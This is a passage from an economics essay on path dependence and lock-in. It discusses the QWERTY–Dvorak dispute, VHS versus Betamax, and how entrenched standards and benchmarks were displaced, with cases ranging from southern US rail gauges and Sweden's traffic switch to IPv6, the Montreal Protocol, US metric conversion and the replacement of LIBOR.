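| Some people have invested in it for longer | They defend it no more than newcomers do | They defend it more |
| A law stops requiring it | Little changes | Use falls |

Builders in regions without railways often chose a different gauge, which fits the prediction of self-reinforcement in the first row. Chile's pension reform offers some evidence on the third row. Younger workers tended to move to the new system, while middle-aged and older workers tended to stay in the old one. But the government had designed the terms to attract the young, so this doesn't show that long membership alone kept the others from switching.

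GDP is harder to test because almost every country already uses it, so there is nowhere to observe a fresh choice of measure. Researchers could instead compare decisions governed by a GDP rule, such as how much to borrow, with decisions that are not. If well-being indicators influenced only the second kind, the rules would be a major reason GDP stays in place. If the indicators influenced neither kind, the reason might be habit, or officials might find GDP more informative.

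Part of GDP's usefulness to officials comes from everyone else using it, so asking them whether they find it useful would not settle the question. In the earlier example of two standards, the old standard was worth 20 to each user, but 10 of that came from all the others using it. Users answering a survey would report the full 20. To separate the two parts, researchers would have to find out what the standard would be worth to someone who was its only user.

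## Whether lock-in preserves inferior choices: the dispute over QWERTY

A keyboard's value to a single user is easier to measure than a statistic's, because researchers can time someone typing. Yet economists have argued for four decades about QWERTY, the standard layout, named after the first six letters of its top row. The argument began with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), in which Paul David claimed that competition had driven the typewriter industry to settle too early on the wrong system.

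### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on his typewriter in 1867. Pressing a key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, and the bars tended to jam when a typist struck keys quickly one after another. The typist could not see the printing, so a stuck bar might produce a string of repeated letters before anyone noticed.

Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics made the last few changes, including moving the R to the top row. Salesmen could then impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER using only that row. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) checked whether this could be a coincidence. The top row holds ten of the 26 letters, so the chance that all seven different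 letters in the name would land there at random is 10/26 × 9/25 × … × 4/20, or roughly 1 in 5,000.

The machine sold slowly at first. It cost $125, and in 1880 the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and two successful ones used the Ideal keyboard. Its home row, where the fingers rest, held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

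David thinks QWERTY won because of touch typing. This method of typing with eight fingers, without hunting for each key, appeared in the late 1880s, and schools and manuals taught it first for Remington's QWERTY layout. Someone who learned QWERTY could then work in more offices, and an office that bought QWERTY machines could choose from more typists. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but trained typists could not easily learn a new one, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY, although their machines had never needed it.

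In 1932 August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a layout designed to reduce hand and finger movement. Hardly anyone switched to it, although, according to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

### How much better the alternative is

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. Puffert agrees that the dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments.

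According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an account on an MIT website, fourteen typists in a 1944 Navy study took an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout, and by the end they were 74 percent faster than before. But Dvorak was reporting on his own invention, and people who practise for that long may get faster on any keyboard. A fair test would give a second group the same amount of practice on QWERTY.

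Other studies found much smaller differences. The three that Liebowitz and Margolis cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated expert typing on a computer and got about 5 percent. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, eight experienced typists typed common letter pairs on both keyboards and were 4.0 percent faster on Dvorak. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, later estimated the advantage at about 10 percent, based on several newer studies.

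Whether a difference of this size matters depends on the cost of retraining. Suppose retraining takes 52 hours, during which the typist does no other work. If the typist then works 74 percent faster, each hour of typing saves 0.74 hours, and the training pays for itself after 52 ÷ 0.74 = 70 hours, or about nine working days. This is close to the ten days in David's article. A smaller advantage takes much longer to repay the same training:

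| Dvorak's advantage | Full-time typist | Someone who types for an hour each working day |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 9 days | 14 weeks |
| 10% | 13 weeks | 2 years |
| 5% | 26 weeks | 4 years |
| 2% | 65 weeks | 10 years |

According to Puffert, the experiments that Liebowitz and Margolis trusted suggest that retraining is never worthwhile. In the table, however, a full-time typist with a 5 percent advantage makes up the 52 hours of retraining in half a year. For retraining never to be worthwhile, it would have to take much longer than 52 hours, or retrained typists would have to gain less than the full advantage. Either could be true, especially since the 52-hour figure was Dvorak's own.

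Large employers did not switch to Dvorak, which is also evidence against the Navy result. A company with 100 full-time typists could have changed all its keyboards without asking anyone else. If retraining had made its typists 74 percent faster, 58 of them could have done the work of 100. David suggests that employers were reluctant to pay for training because typists could take their skills to another job. But few other offices had Dvorak machines, so these skills would have been unusually hard to use elsewhere.

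Beginners have no habits to unlearn, so even a small advantage should matter to them. Kay points out that a product 2 to 6 percent better than its rival would normally win unless something prevented it. For most of the twentieth century, anyone who learned Dvorak would have had trouble finding a machine to use. Computers have largely removed this obstacle. When David wrote his article, the Apple IIc already had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, though he doubted people would use it much. Today someone who wants to change layouts hardly needs to wait for others, so QWERTY probably persists mainly because of the effort each user would have to make to switch.

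### Whether it was an accident

Scholars also disagree about whether chance made QWERTY the standard. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged a popular story that QWERTY won because of a single typing contest. They showed that typists using other keyboards had won other well-known contests. Puffert thinks this misses David's main argument, which was about typing schools. Liebowitz and Margolis also suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists for the offices that bought their machines, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so when QWERTY was becoming dominant.

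Kay studied the typewriter's mechanism, in which 44 typebars hung in a circle and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. He concluded that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jams as its designers could have found in 1873. In 2011 he took this as strong support for David's argument, because the jams were a temporary problem and the layout remained in use after they ended.

By 2013 Kay argued that QWERTY would usually win if history were run again. In *QWERTY and the Search for Optimality* (Kay, 2013), he described the layout as creative design within a highly efficient system, no longer as an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that earlier accounts ignored the competitive and intellectual property strategies behind the design.

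If Kay is right, QWERTY is a poor example of a small accident with large effects. It can still be an example of lock-in, because a layout designed to prevent jams remained in use on machines that could not jam.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In their 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis complained that writers on path dependence were conflating three different claims. They illustrated each claim with hypothetical facts about the video formats VHS and Betamax, then turned to the real history.

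- **First degree:** The two formats are equally good, and chance events lead everyone to VHS. The outcome depends on history, but nobody is worse off because of it.
- **Second degree:** Buyers choose VHS and later discover that Betamax would have been better. They may regret the choice, but they could not have known at the time.
- **Third degree:** Enough information exists to show that Betamax is better, and a feasible way of getting everyone to use it would gain more than it cost, but people still end up with VHS. This might happen if most buyers preferred Betamax but none of them knew that the others did too.

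Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence would show that a market had failed, because only it is a remediable inefficiency. If the formats are equally good, there is nothing to correct. If nobody could have known which was better, a government with the same information would have done no better than the buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis also treat the cost of organizing a change like any other cost, so staying with the old format is efficient if persuading millions of people to switch would cost more than the switch is worth.

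Some of David's claims about QWERTY, such as his remark that one thing led to another, are only first-degree. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, and people knew this, QWERTY would be a third-degree case. Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar complaint in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). They wrote that the past's influence on the future is hard to deny, but that it does not establish the "juicy version" of the theory, in which people are stuck with choices that no longer suit them.

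### Why a known error should not last

Their argument against third-degree path dependence is that a known error is an opportunity to make money. Suppose a better standard would be worth 100 more to its users, and moving everyone to it would cost 60. Whoever arranged the move could share the remaining 40 with the users, and a worse error would leave more to share.

In a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Liebowitz and Margolis object that David's account of competition leaves out several ways a better standard can gain users. Its owner can pay for the switch with early discounts, as in Arthur's example. Someone who recognizes its value but doesn't own it can buy the rights while others still expect it to fail. Suppliers can also advertise, rent out equipment or offer guarantees to nervous customers.

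The owner of a better standard can offer users more than a rival can, even if it captures only part of the benefit. If standard B creates 200 of value and its owner can collect 60 percent, that owner can offer users up to 120. If standard A creates 100, its owner can offer at most 100, even if it can collect all of the value.

A claim of third-degree path dependence is difficult to defend. If nobody knows that the alternative is better, the error is only second-degree. If somebody does know, anyone making the claim has to explain why nobody has profited from correcting the error. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote in 1995 that they had seen no convincing case of a market keeping a remediable error in place.

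### What the argument leaves out

Puffert replied that people usually lack foresight when a product is new. Kenneth Arrow's observation that Arthur's models apply where people base their expectations on limited information supports this. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, adds examples. The Remington engineers who completed QWERTY never imagined touch-typing manuals. The engineers who designed IBM's personal computer did not consider how much memory people would need to run a word processor, a spreadsheet and a network connection at the same time. David doesn't blame either group, since they were dealing sensibly with the immediate problem, but larger systems then grew up around what they had built.

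Liebowitz and Margolis would count these as second-degree cases. David objects more fundamentally to the classification itself. In their third degree, people know they would gain by switching even after all the costs, including those of negotiating with each other. Rational people in that position would already have switched, so such cases are bound to be rare. We can therefore learn very little from their rarity about how much harm lock-in does.

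Suppose again that a better standard would have been worth 100 more to users than the one they chose:

| Cost of moving now | What users do | Loss compared with choosing the better standard at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Stay | 100 |
| 60 | Move | 60 |

Neither outcome is a remediable inefficiency, because users who stay would have to spend at least as much to correct the error as it costs them, and users who move have already corrected it. But both groups have lost something through the original choice. David mentions preparing old software for the year 2000. People counted the spending as productive investment, although part of it was the delayed cost of earlier decisions.

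These losses matter most to people who have not yet chosen. David thinks governments should often try to keep options open for longer than the market would, until people know more about the alternatives. He does not conclude that governments should pick winning technologies. Waiting also has drawbacks, so this advice is useful only where people are likely to learn something in time.

David also argues that a remedy can be public as well as private. Liebowitz and Margolis took the idea of remediability from the economist Oliver Williamson, who distinguished between what private parties can arrange and what public authorities can. Even if no entrepreneur has corrected an error, a government might be able to do so for less than the correction is worth. Puffert adds that institutions can create the cost of a remedy, as compensation rules did for Britain's coal wagons, the strongest candidate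 for a third-degree case.

Liebowitz and Margolis's test seems right for deciding whether to replace an existing standard. If switching costs 120 and brings benefits worth 100, users should keep the standard they have, however bad the original choice was. But the test is a poor measure of the losses from lock-in, because it leaves out every error that would now cost more to correct than the correction is worth.

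### VHS and Betamax

The history of VHS and Betamax supports parts of both arguments. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975. Its cassette was the size of a paperback and could record for one hour. Sony's rival JVC, a subsidiary of Matsushita, made the VHS cassette larger so that it could hold two hours, enough for a film.

The American company RCA wanted a machine that could record a football game, which takes about three hours. Sony had already announced a two-hour Betamax, but six weeks after RCA's request Matsushita had a VHS machine that could record for four hours. RCA began selling it in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines in the United States, cut their price to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By mid-1979 VHS led by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax's world share had fallen to 12 percent.

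Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years and still lost. They also found little support for the common belief that Betamax had a better picture. *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture in two reviews and the Betamax picture in one, and found no difference in another. Buyers preferred VHS on playing time, the feature that clearly separated the formats.

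Arthur suggested that VHS won because of video rental shops, which stocked more films for the more popular format and so attracted more buyers to it. Puffert describes a 1992 study by Michael Cusumano, Yiorgos Mylonadis and Richard Rosenbloom, which confirmed this effect but found that the rental market developed only after VHS had a strong lead. Rentals therefore help explain why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax, but not how VHS got ahead.

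Cusumano and his co-authors attribute VHS's early lead to both playing time and strategy. JVC shared its format with several major competitors, which quickly built large factories, while Sony went ahead without major partners. Suppliers and distributors then backed VHS because they saw others doing so. Liebowitz and Margolis give strategy less weight, because Sony also recruited partners, including Toshiba and Sanyo, and the two sides matched each other's prices.

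Betamax could record for up to five hours by the early 1980s, when most manufacturers were abandoning it. Puffert suggests that a temporary weakness may therefore have had a lasting effect. Stan Liebowitz replied in 2002 that the larger VHS cassette had a permanent advantage, because it could run more tape past the recording head and so give a better picture for the same playing time.

The evidence about foresight is mixed too. David says that neither side expected recorded films and rental shops to become important. But Rosenbloom told Puffert that companies did foresee a market for recorded films, and that this was largely why they expected a single format to win. If so, foresight helped the leading format, because companies that expected one winner had more reason to join whichever side was ahead.

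The VHS and Betamax case is good evidence against the claim that an inferior format won, but it doesn't rule out path dependence. It is also an easy test for Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy, because both formats had wealthy owners who could pay to promote them, and VHS overtook Betamax only a few years after home recorders went on sale. No one could profit in the same way from replacing an exam that schools had used for decades.

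### A checklist for harmful lock-in

Someone who claims that lock-in is keeping a bad choice in place should be able to show four things:

1. A better option exists.
2. People know that it is better.
3. The gain from moving exceeds the full cost, including equipment, retraining and negotiation.
4. Something specific blocks the move.

The claim that lock-in preserves an inferior choice fails unless the gain from switching exceeds the full cost. The obstacle to switching must be one that somebody could remove for less than the switch would gain, or one that makes switching cost the person who decides more than it costs everyone taken together.

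QWERTY probably meets the first condition, since most estimates put Dvorak ahead by 2 to 10 percent. That gain may be too small to justify relearning for a trained typist, but computers have removed most of the obstacle to switching for everyone else. The claim that VHS was a harmful choice doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody has shown that Betamax was better for most buyers.

Researchers in these disputes could compare typing speeds and recording times, which do not depend on which standard won, and the players in Hossain and Morgan's experiment knew what each platform paid. Knowing that another option is better is much harder when the only evidence is the measure in dispute.

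Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a new mathematics exam is better than the old one. It tries the new exam in some schools and gives the pupils both papers:

| | Average on the old exam | Average on the new exam |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils taught for the old exam | 70 | 62 |
| Pupils taught for the new exam | 62 | 70 |

The trial looks like a failure if the ministry judges schools by the old exam and a success if it uses the new one. Neither result shows which pupils understand more mathematics. The ministry needs a measure that neither group has prepared for, such as an unfamiliar set of problems or the pupils' later results at university. University results would take several years to arrive, and in the meantime most schools would keep buying textbooks for the old exam.

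## How entrenched technical standards were displaced

Railway managers in the American South of the 1880s knew that another standard would serve them better, but they needed a way to change together. Most of their rails were 5 feet apart, while almost all the track in the rest of the country had Stephenson's gauge or one close enough for the same trains. The managers paid for the difference every time a freight car crossed from one gauge to the other.

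### Two days in 1886

In the 1850s, workers at each break of gauge moved freight from one train to another by hand, which delayed it by a day. Later, steam hoists lifted each car off its wheels so that workers could roll a set of the other gauge underneath. This took a few minutes per car, but trains had to queue, and the yards had to store acres of spare wheel sets. The mismatched cars damaged the track, ran slowly and sometimes tipped over on curves. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific railway spent $32,365 on its breaks of gauge in 1884, more than three times its net income that year (Gross 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*).

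Few railways could solve the problem alone. If a line at the edge of the region converted, the break would move to the far end of that line, and if a line in the interior converted, its traffic would have to cross two breaks. Two large lines to the Midwest, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, converted by themselves in 1881 and 1885. Their conversions put pressure on their competitors and showed them how to convert.

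The other railways already had a cartel that could make them act together. They and the coastal steamship companies had formed the Southern Railway & Steamship Association in 1875, after a series of price wars. The association set freight rates and allotted each carrier a share of the traffic on competitive routes. Members deposited 20 percent of their revenue with the association, which used the money to compensate the others when a carrier exceeded its share. It also kept agents at stations, audited its members' accounts and cut off through traffic to railways that refused to join.

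At their convention in July 1885, the member railways agreed to convert the following year. In February 1886 they settled on 31 May and 1 June for the change. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than the standard, because the Pennsylvania Railroad used it and they expected it to make altering the wheels cheaper. Trains could run on both widths.

In the preceding weeks, the railways prepared their track and took some locomotives and cars out of service to adjust them. On the evening of 30 May all traffic stopped. Workers then shifted one rail three inches inwards along each line, and trains were running again on 1 June. Gross checked the scale of the change in a railway directory, which shows that the South had 13,006 fewer miles of 5-foot track in 1887 than in 1885.

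Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile. The Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railway, spent 37 percent of a year's net income on it. The Cincinnati line spent nearly twice as much per mile, but it could expect to recover the money in about 19 months, judging by its direct costs from breaks of gauge the year before.

### What the cartel contributed

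Gross used the cartel's records to study freight on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. Steamships avoided the breaks of gauge, so he compared their traffic with the railways'. A break adds the same cost to a short journey as to a long one, so its removal should matter most on short routes. On the shorter routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent. On the longer ones, it fell from 23 to 19 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect disappeared at about 700 to 750 miles.

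The railways took this traffic from the steamships, and Gross found no effect on total shipments. Hardly any of the cartel's freight rates changed in the year after the conversion, and the few that did went up slightly. Investors seem to have expected the railways to keep the savings. By the end of June, Louisville & Nashville shares had risen 17 percentage points more than expected from the general movement of railway shares, while shares of railways in the interior of the South had no such gain.

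In Gross's model, the cartel gave the railways somewhere to agree on a date and let them recover the cost of moving the rails. Railways that competed on price would have had to pass the savings on to their customers, leaving nothing to pay for the work.

There is stronger evidence that the cartel kept prices up than that the conversion depended on it. Almost all railways in other regions had adopted the standard gauge by the early 1880s without this cartel, and Gross accepts that the South might have followed eventually. The cartel therefore probably explains why so many railways changed at once better than why they changed at all. The finding on total shipments is based on comparing shorter routes with longer ones over four years, so it could miss an increase that was equal on all routes or came later.

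### Governments that could set the date

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five o'clock in the morning on 3 September 1967. In a non-binding referendum in 1955, about 83 percent of voters had chosen to stay on the left, but Parliament decided in 1963 to make the change. Norway, Denmark and Finland already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left, which suited right-hand traffic. The government paid for the switch through a special tax on vehicles.

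Once drivers believed the switch would happen on the set date, they had every reason to comply, since anyone who kept to the left would meet traffic head-on. It was harder to win support beforehand, because voters could easily picture the cost and confusion of the change, while each would benefit only slightly. If the referendum had been binding, Sweden would presumably have kept left for longer.

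The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, replaced its communication protocol, NCP, with TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Unlike NCP, TCP/IP could link separate networks to each other. A transition plan by the computer scientist Jon Postel, published in November 1981, gave sites just over a year to convert. In the meantime, a few computers that ran both protocols would relay mail and files between sites that had converted and sites that had not. The network's managers briefly switched off NCP twice during 1982 to alert sites that had done nothing, but some still missed the deadline.

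The Defense Department could insist on the date because it paid for the network, which had only a few hundred computers. The relays made it easier to move early, and because they were temporary, they gave no one a reason to keep NCP.

### A converter for electric current

Thomas Edison's first power station, which opened in New York in 1882, supplied direct current at 110 volts. It could not economically send power more than about a mile, as Millard (1992) explains in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems and the Persistence of Direct Current*. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and a wire wastes energy in proportion to the square of the current. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, so the same wire wastes a hundredth as much energy. Transformers could raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again at the other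 end, but they did not work with direct current.

Alternating current made it possible to build large power stations outside cities, but customers had good reasons to keep direct current. Its motors started better under heavy loads and gave finer control of speed, which mattered for trams and lifts. A city that switched entirely to alternating current would have had to replace motors that worked well with ones that did some jobs worse.

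The rotary converter, which the American inventor Charles Bradley patented in the late 1880s, could convert alternating current to direct current and vice versa. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, credit it with helping alternating current to expand and drive out direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910. Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, summarizes their argument as being that the device worked equally well in both directions but favored alternating current in the competition.

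Alternating-current and direct-current suppliers needed different things from conversion. A distant alternating-current station could now supply a city's existing direct-current network, so the network's owner could close its small, expensive power stations while its customers kept their motors. Converting in the other direction would not have made a small direct-current station any cheaper to run. Even the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, which became famous as a victory for alternating current, sold much of its power to customers who converted it. The largest of these customers was a transport company that needed 600-volt direct current, and the next was an electricity company in Buffalo.

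The converter also kept direct current in use. In 1896 the engineer Charles Steinmetz recommended distributing direct current wherever there were enough customers to pay for a substation. According to ETHW's *AC vs. DC*, direct current remained the main supply in cities for about three decades. By 1920 most electricity companies found the substations too expensive and were switching their customers to alternating current, but New York's did not start until 1928. The last direct-current customer in Manhattan was disconnected in 2007. So "driving out" is a fair description of what happened to direct-current generation, but much less so of what happened to direct-current use.

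### Why a converter can slow the last users down

Berg also noted that converters can weaken the incentive to standardize. The example of the two standards shows why. In it, an organization gets 20 if everyone uses the old standard and 22 if everyone uses the new one. The table shows how much the first and last organizations to move would gain, depending on how much of the usual benefit of sharing a standard a converter preserves.

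| Benefit preserved by the converter | First to move gains | Last to move gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 12 |
| Half | −3 | 7 |
| 80% | 0 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 2 |

Without a converter between the old and new standards, nobody wants to switch first, but once the others have switched, the last user has a strong reason to follow. With a perfect converter, each user gains only the new standard's own advantages, whatever the others do, so anyone whose switching cost exceeds that gain will never switch. Alternating current was far better for sending power over long distances, so it was adopted quickly for that use, but it was not clearly better for running trams.

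The internet's move to a new address system has been slow for a similar reason. Addresses in the older system, IPv4, have 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers realized in the early 1990s that these would run out, and in December 1995 they published the first specification of a successor, IPv6. Its addresses have 128 binary digits, enough for any foreseeable number of devices, but a computer that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4.

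Networks had no common date for switching from IPv4 to IPv6. They could run both systems side by side or use translators between them. They could also put many devices behind a single IPv4 address, a technique its designers presented in 1994 as a short-term measure. The internet kept working after the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. Organizations that needed more addresses shared existing ones more widely or bought them from others.

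According to Google's measurements, about 1 percent of its users connected over IPv6 at the start of 2013 and a little under half in late 2025, thirty years after the first specification. These figures cover users, not websites, many of which still have only IPv4 addresses.

A company with enough IPv4 addresses gains little from adopting IPv6. It has to pay to run both systems until nearly everyone it deals with has moved to IPv6, so the main saving has to wait for the slowest users. Adoption has been faster in networks with many new customers and few IPv4 addresses, such as those of India's mobile operators.

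The ARPANET's managers had avoided this by announcing from the beginning when the old protocol would stop working, but nobody can set such a date for the whole internet.

### Making it pay to join

Countries that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, had a different problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A country that gave up CFCs would pay the whole cost of doing so but share the benefit with everyone. It could do better still by continuing to use them while all the others gave them up, and agreeing on a date would not have removed that incentive.

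The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade restrictions to make staying out less attractive. Its members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and it provided for later limits on exports to non-members and on trade in products that contained CFCs. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer countries with which to trade these goods. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once enough countries had joined, the others would do better to join too, much as users follow when a new standard passes its tipping threshold.

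The treaty also reduced the risk of ratifying early. It would take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so a country that ratified early didn't have to cut its own use while the large consumers stayed out.

Substitutes made the cuts cheaper, and a ban on CFCs could benefit a company that had a substitute to sell. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

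The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The trade limits, the substitutes and the fund all arrived within a few years, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. The timing suggests that the threat of losing trade was not enough to make China and India join. That threat was never fully tested, because so few countries stayed out long enough for the trade limits to hurt them.

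### Going around the installed base

In November 1999 a US court found that Microsoft supplied more than 95 percent of the operating systems for ordinary personal computers. The court said an indirect network effect between buyers and software developers protected this position. Windows had more than 70,000 programs. IBM's rival system, OS/2, had about 2,500 programs and a tenth of the market at its peak, although IBM had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers.

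Smartphones avoided this barrier because their buyers didn't expect them to run Windows programs. Apple's iPhone went on sale in 2007, and the first phone with Google's Android system followed in 2008. People bought smartphones to make calls, take photographs and use the web away from their desks, and they often kept a Windows computer as well. In March 2017 the web analytics firm StatCounter recorded slightly more internet use from Android devices than from Windows ones.

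Nobody had to persuade Windows users to switch together, and most kept using Windows. It is still the usual system on desktop computers, so a firm whose accounts depend on a Windows program is about as locked in as it was in 1999. Smartphones also created their own network effect, and Microsoft's phones later failed largely because developers preferred to write apps for Apple's and Google's.

### The metric system in the United States

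*A Metric America*, a 1971 report to Congress by the US National Bureau of Standards, recommended that the country change to metric units over ten years. The Metric Conversion Act of 1975 dropped the ten-year deadline and set up a board to coordinate the change. The board could publish information and help industries plan, but it could not compel anyone to convert. It reported that it lacked a clear mandate from Congress, and the Reagan administration closed it in 1982.

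Congress tried again in 1988, when it named the metric system the preferred system for trade and told federal agencies to use it where practical. Highway builders were supposed to switch too, but Congress postponed their deadline and then made the change optional in 1998.

Some parts of the economy did go metric. Car makers changed their designs, partly because they bought and sold parts in other countries. Wine and spirits bottlers changed because a federal regulator required metric sizes, from 1979 for wine and 1980 for spirits. This suggests that a firm date could have worked elsewhere, although the regulator had direct authority over the bottlers, and replacing one industry's bottles is much easier than replacing every road sign, machine tool and property record.

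The lack of compulsion may not be the whole explanation. Australia, which began converting in 1970 and changed its road signs in 1974, relied more heavily on foreign trade than the United States did. Americans could also convert one product at a time, because selling drinks by the litre doesn't require road signs in kilometres. This made voluntary change possible, but it also meant that people who kept the old units lost little by doing so.

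### The cases side by side

The year in which people recognized a problem is often a matter of judgement, so the table says where each count starts.

| Case | Who had to agree | Who paid | Time taken | What could have blocked it, or did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern railways | The railways in one cartel | Each railway, which then kept the savings | 10 months from the decision, though the costs were known by the 1870s | Interior lines refusing, or competition taking away the savings |
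| Swedish traffic | Parliament | Vehicle owners, through a tax | 12 years from the referendum | A binding referendum |
| ARPANET | One government department | Mostly the same department | 9 years from the first published design of TCP in 1974 | Sites that it could not disconnect |
| Alternating current | Each electricity company for itself | Electricity companies and their customers | About 20 years for generation, over a century for the last users | Having to scrap direct-current motors at once |
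| IPv6 | Tens of thousands of networks | Each network | Over 30 years, still incomplete | Address sharing and the cost of running both systems |
| CFCs | 11 countries with two-thirds of consumption, then the rest | Producers and consumers, with aid for poorer countries | 13 years from the first warning to the treaty | Large consumers staying out, or no substitutes |
| Smartphones | Nobody | Buyers who wanted a phone | 17 years from the court's finding to Android's lead | A need to run Windows programs |
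| US metric units | Federal and state governments and most industries | Each firm or agency | Still incomplete 55 years after the 1971 report | No power to set a general date |

In each of the quick changes, somebody could set a date and impose consequences on anyone who ignored it. The railways' cartel could do this because it already controlled its members' traffic and revenue, and the Defense Department could because it ran the network. The number of people affected is a poor guide to how long a change took. Millions of Swedish drivers switched overnight, while a much smaller number of network operators have spent three decades moving to IPv6.

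That power also made mistakes more expensive. If the 4-foot-9-inch gauge had proved unsuitable, the southern railways would have had 13,000 miles of it before they found out. They could be fairly confident because the Pennsylvania Railroad already used that gauge, and the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio had shown that a large southern line could be converted. Anyone setting a common date needs such evidence beforehand, whereas an electricity company could test a converter by connecting one district to it.

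## How entrenched measures were displaced

A rail gauge works as long as everyone uses the same one, but a measure also has to be accurate. Anyone who wants to replace a measure needs evidence that it is inaccurate and a way for its users to switch together. Reformers had varying degrees of evidence and coordination when they tried to replace an interest rate, a kidney-function formula, a credit score and an examination.

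### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, represented the interest rate that large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. Each working day, a panel of banks estimated the rate they would have to pay. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. It did this for five currencies and seven loan lengths, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's note *The Future of LIBOR*.

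Lenders wrote benchmark interest rates such as LIBOR into loans, mortgages and derivatives, for example by charging a company LIBOR plus 2 percent. In 2012 the Wheatley Review, an inquiry for the British government, put the contracts that used LIBOR at $300 trillion or more. That was the total on which people calculated interest, and far less money changed hands.

The panel banks held such contracts too, so they could profit by moving the rate. Suppose 16 banks submit 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on up to 1.15 percent. The middle eight figures, 1.04 to 1.11, average 1.075. If the bank that submitted 1.04 submits 1.20 instead, the administrator discards the 1.20, but the middle eight now run from 1.05 to 1.12 and the average rises to 1.085. On a contract for $10 billion, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over three months.

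Traders at several banks did ask colleagues for such changes. During the financial crisis, some banks also gave low estimates to look healthier than they were. Journalists suspected this in 2008 because the estimates did not match the price of insurance against the same banks' default. Investigators later found proof in the banks' messages. Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. Regulators in several countries fined other banks, as Burroughes recalled in *Get Ready To Say Goodbye To LIBOR, Says UK Regulator Chief* (2017).

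Better supervision improved the way banks made their estimates, but they still had few transactions to base them on. In 2017, Andrew Bailey ran the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator that had supervised LIBOR since 2013. In *The future of LIBOR* (Bailey, 2017), he explained that banks had largely stopped borrowing in the way that LIBOR described. For one currency and loan length, about a dozen banks submitted figures every working day, but in all of 2016 they made only 15 transactions between them that might have counted.

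Users told the FCA that they stayed with LIBOR mostly because others used it, and because contracts based on other rates were less established and harder to trade. Many did not need the part of LIBOR that reflected the risk of lending to banks. That part raised a company's loan payments when banks looked less safe, without any benefit to the company.

Nobody could rewrite all the contracts that referred to LIBOR, but the FCA was keeping the rate going. It had spent years persuading banks to stay on the panels, since one departure might lead to others. It could also compel them to contribute, but only for a limited time. Andrew Bailey, the FCA's chief executive, asked the 20 panel banks to continue voluntarily until the end of 2021, and said that the FCA would then stop persuading or compelling them. He had seen the effect of a fixed date in Switzerland, where people had known for some time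 that a rate called TOIS would not survive but began serious work on replacing it only after they agreed when it would end.

Some users still hoped that LIBOR would continue. A year later, Bailey (2018) repeated the deadline in *Interest rate benchmark reform*, and American and international authorities issued similar statements at the same time. Mondaq titled its article *Time to abandon hope*, which it took to be their overall message.

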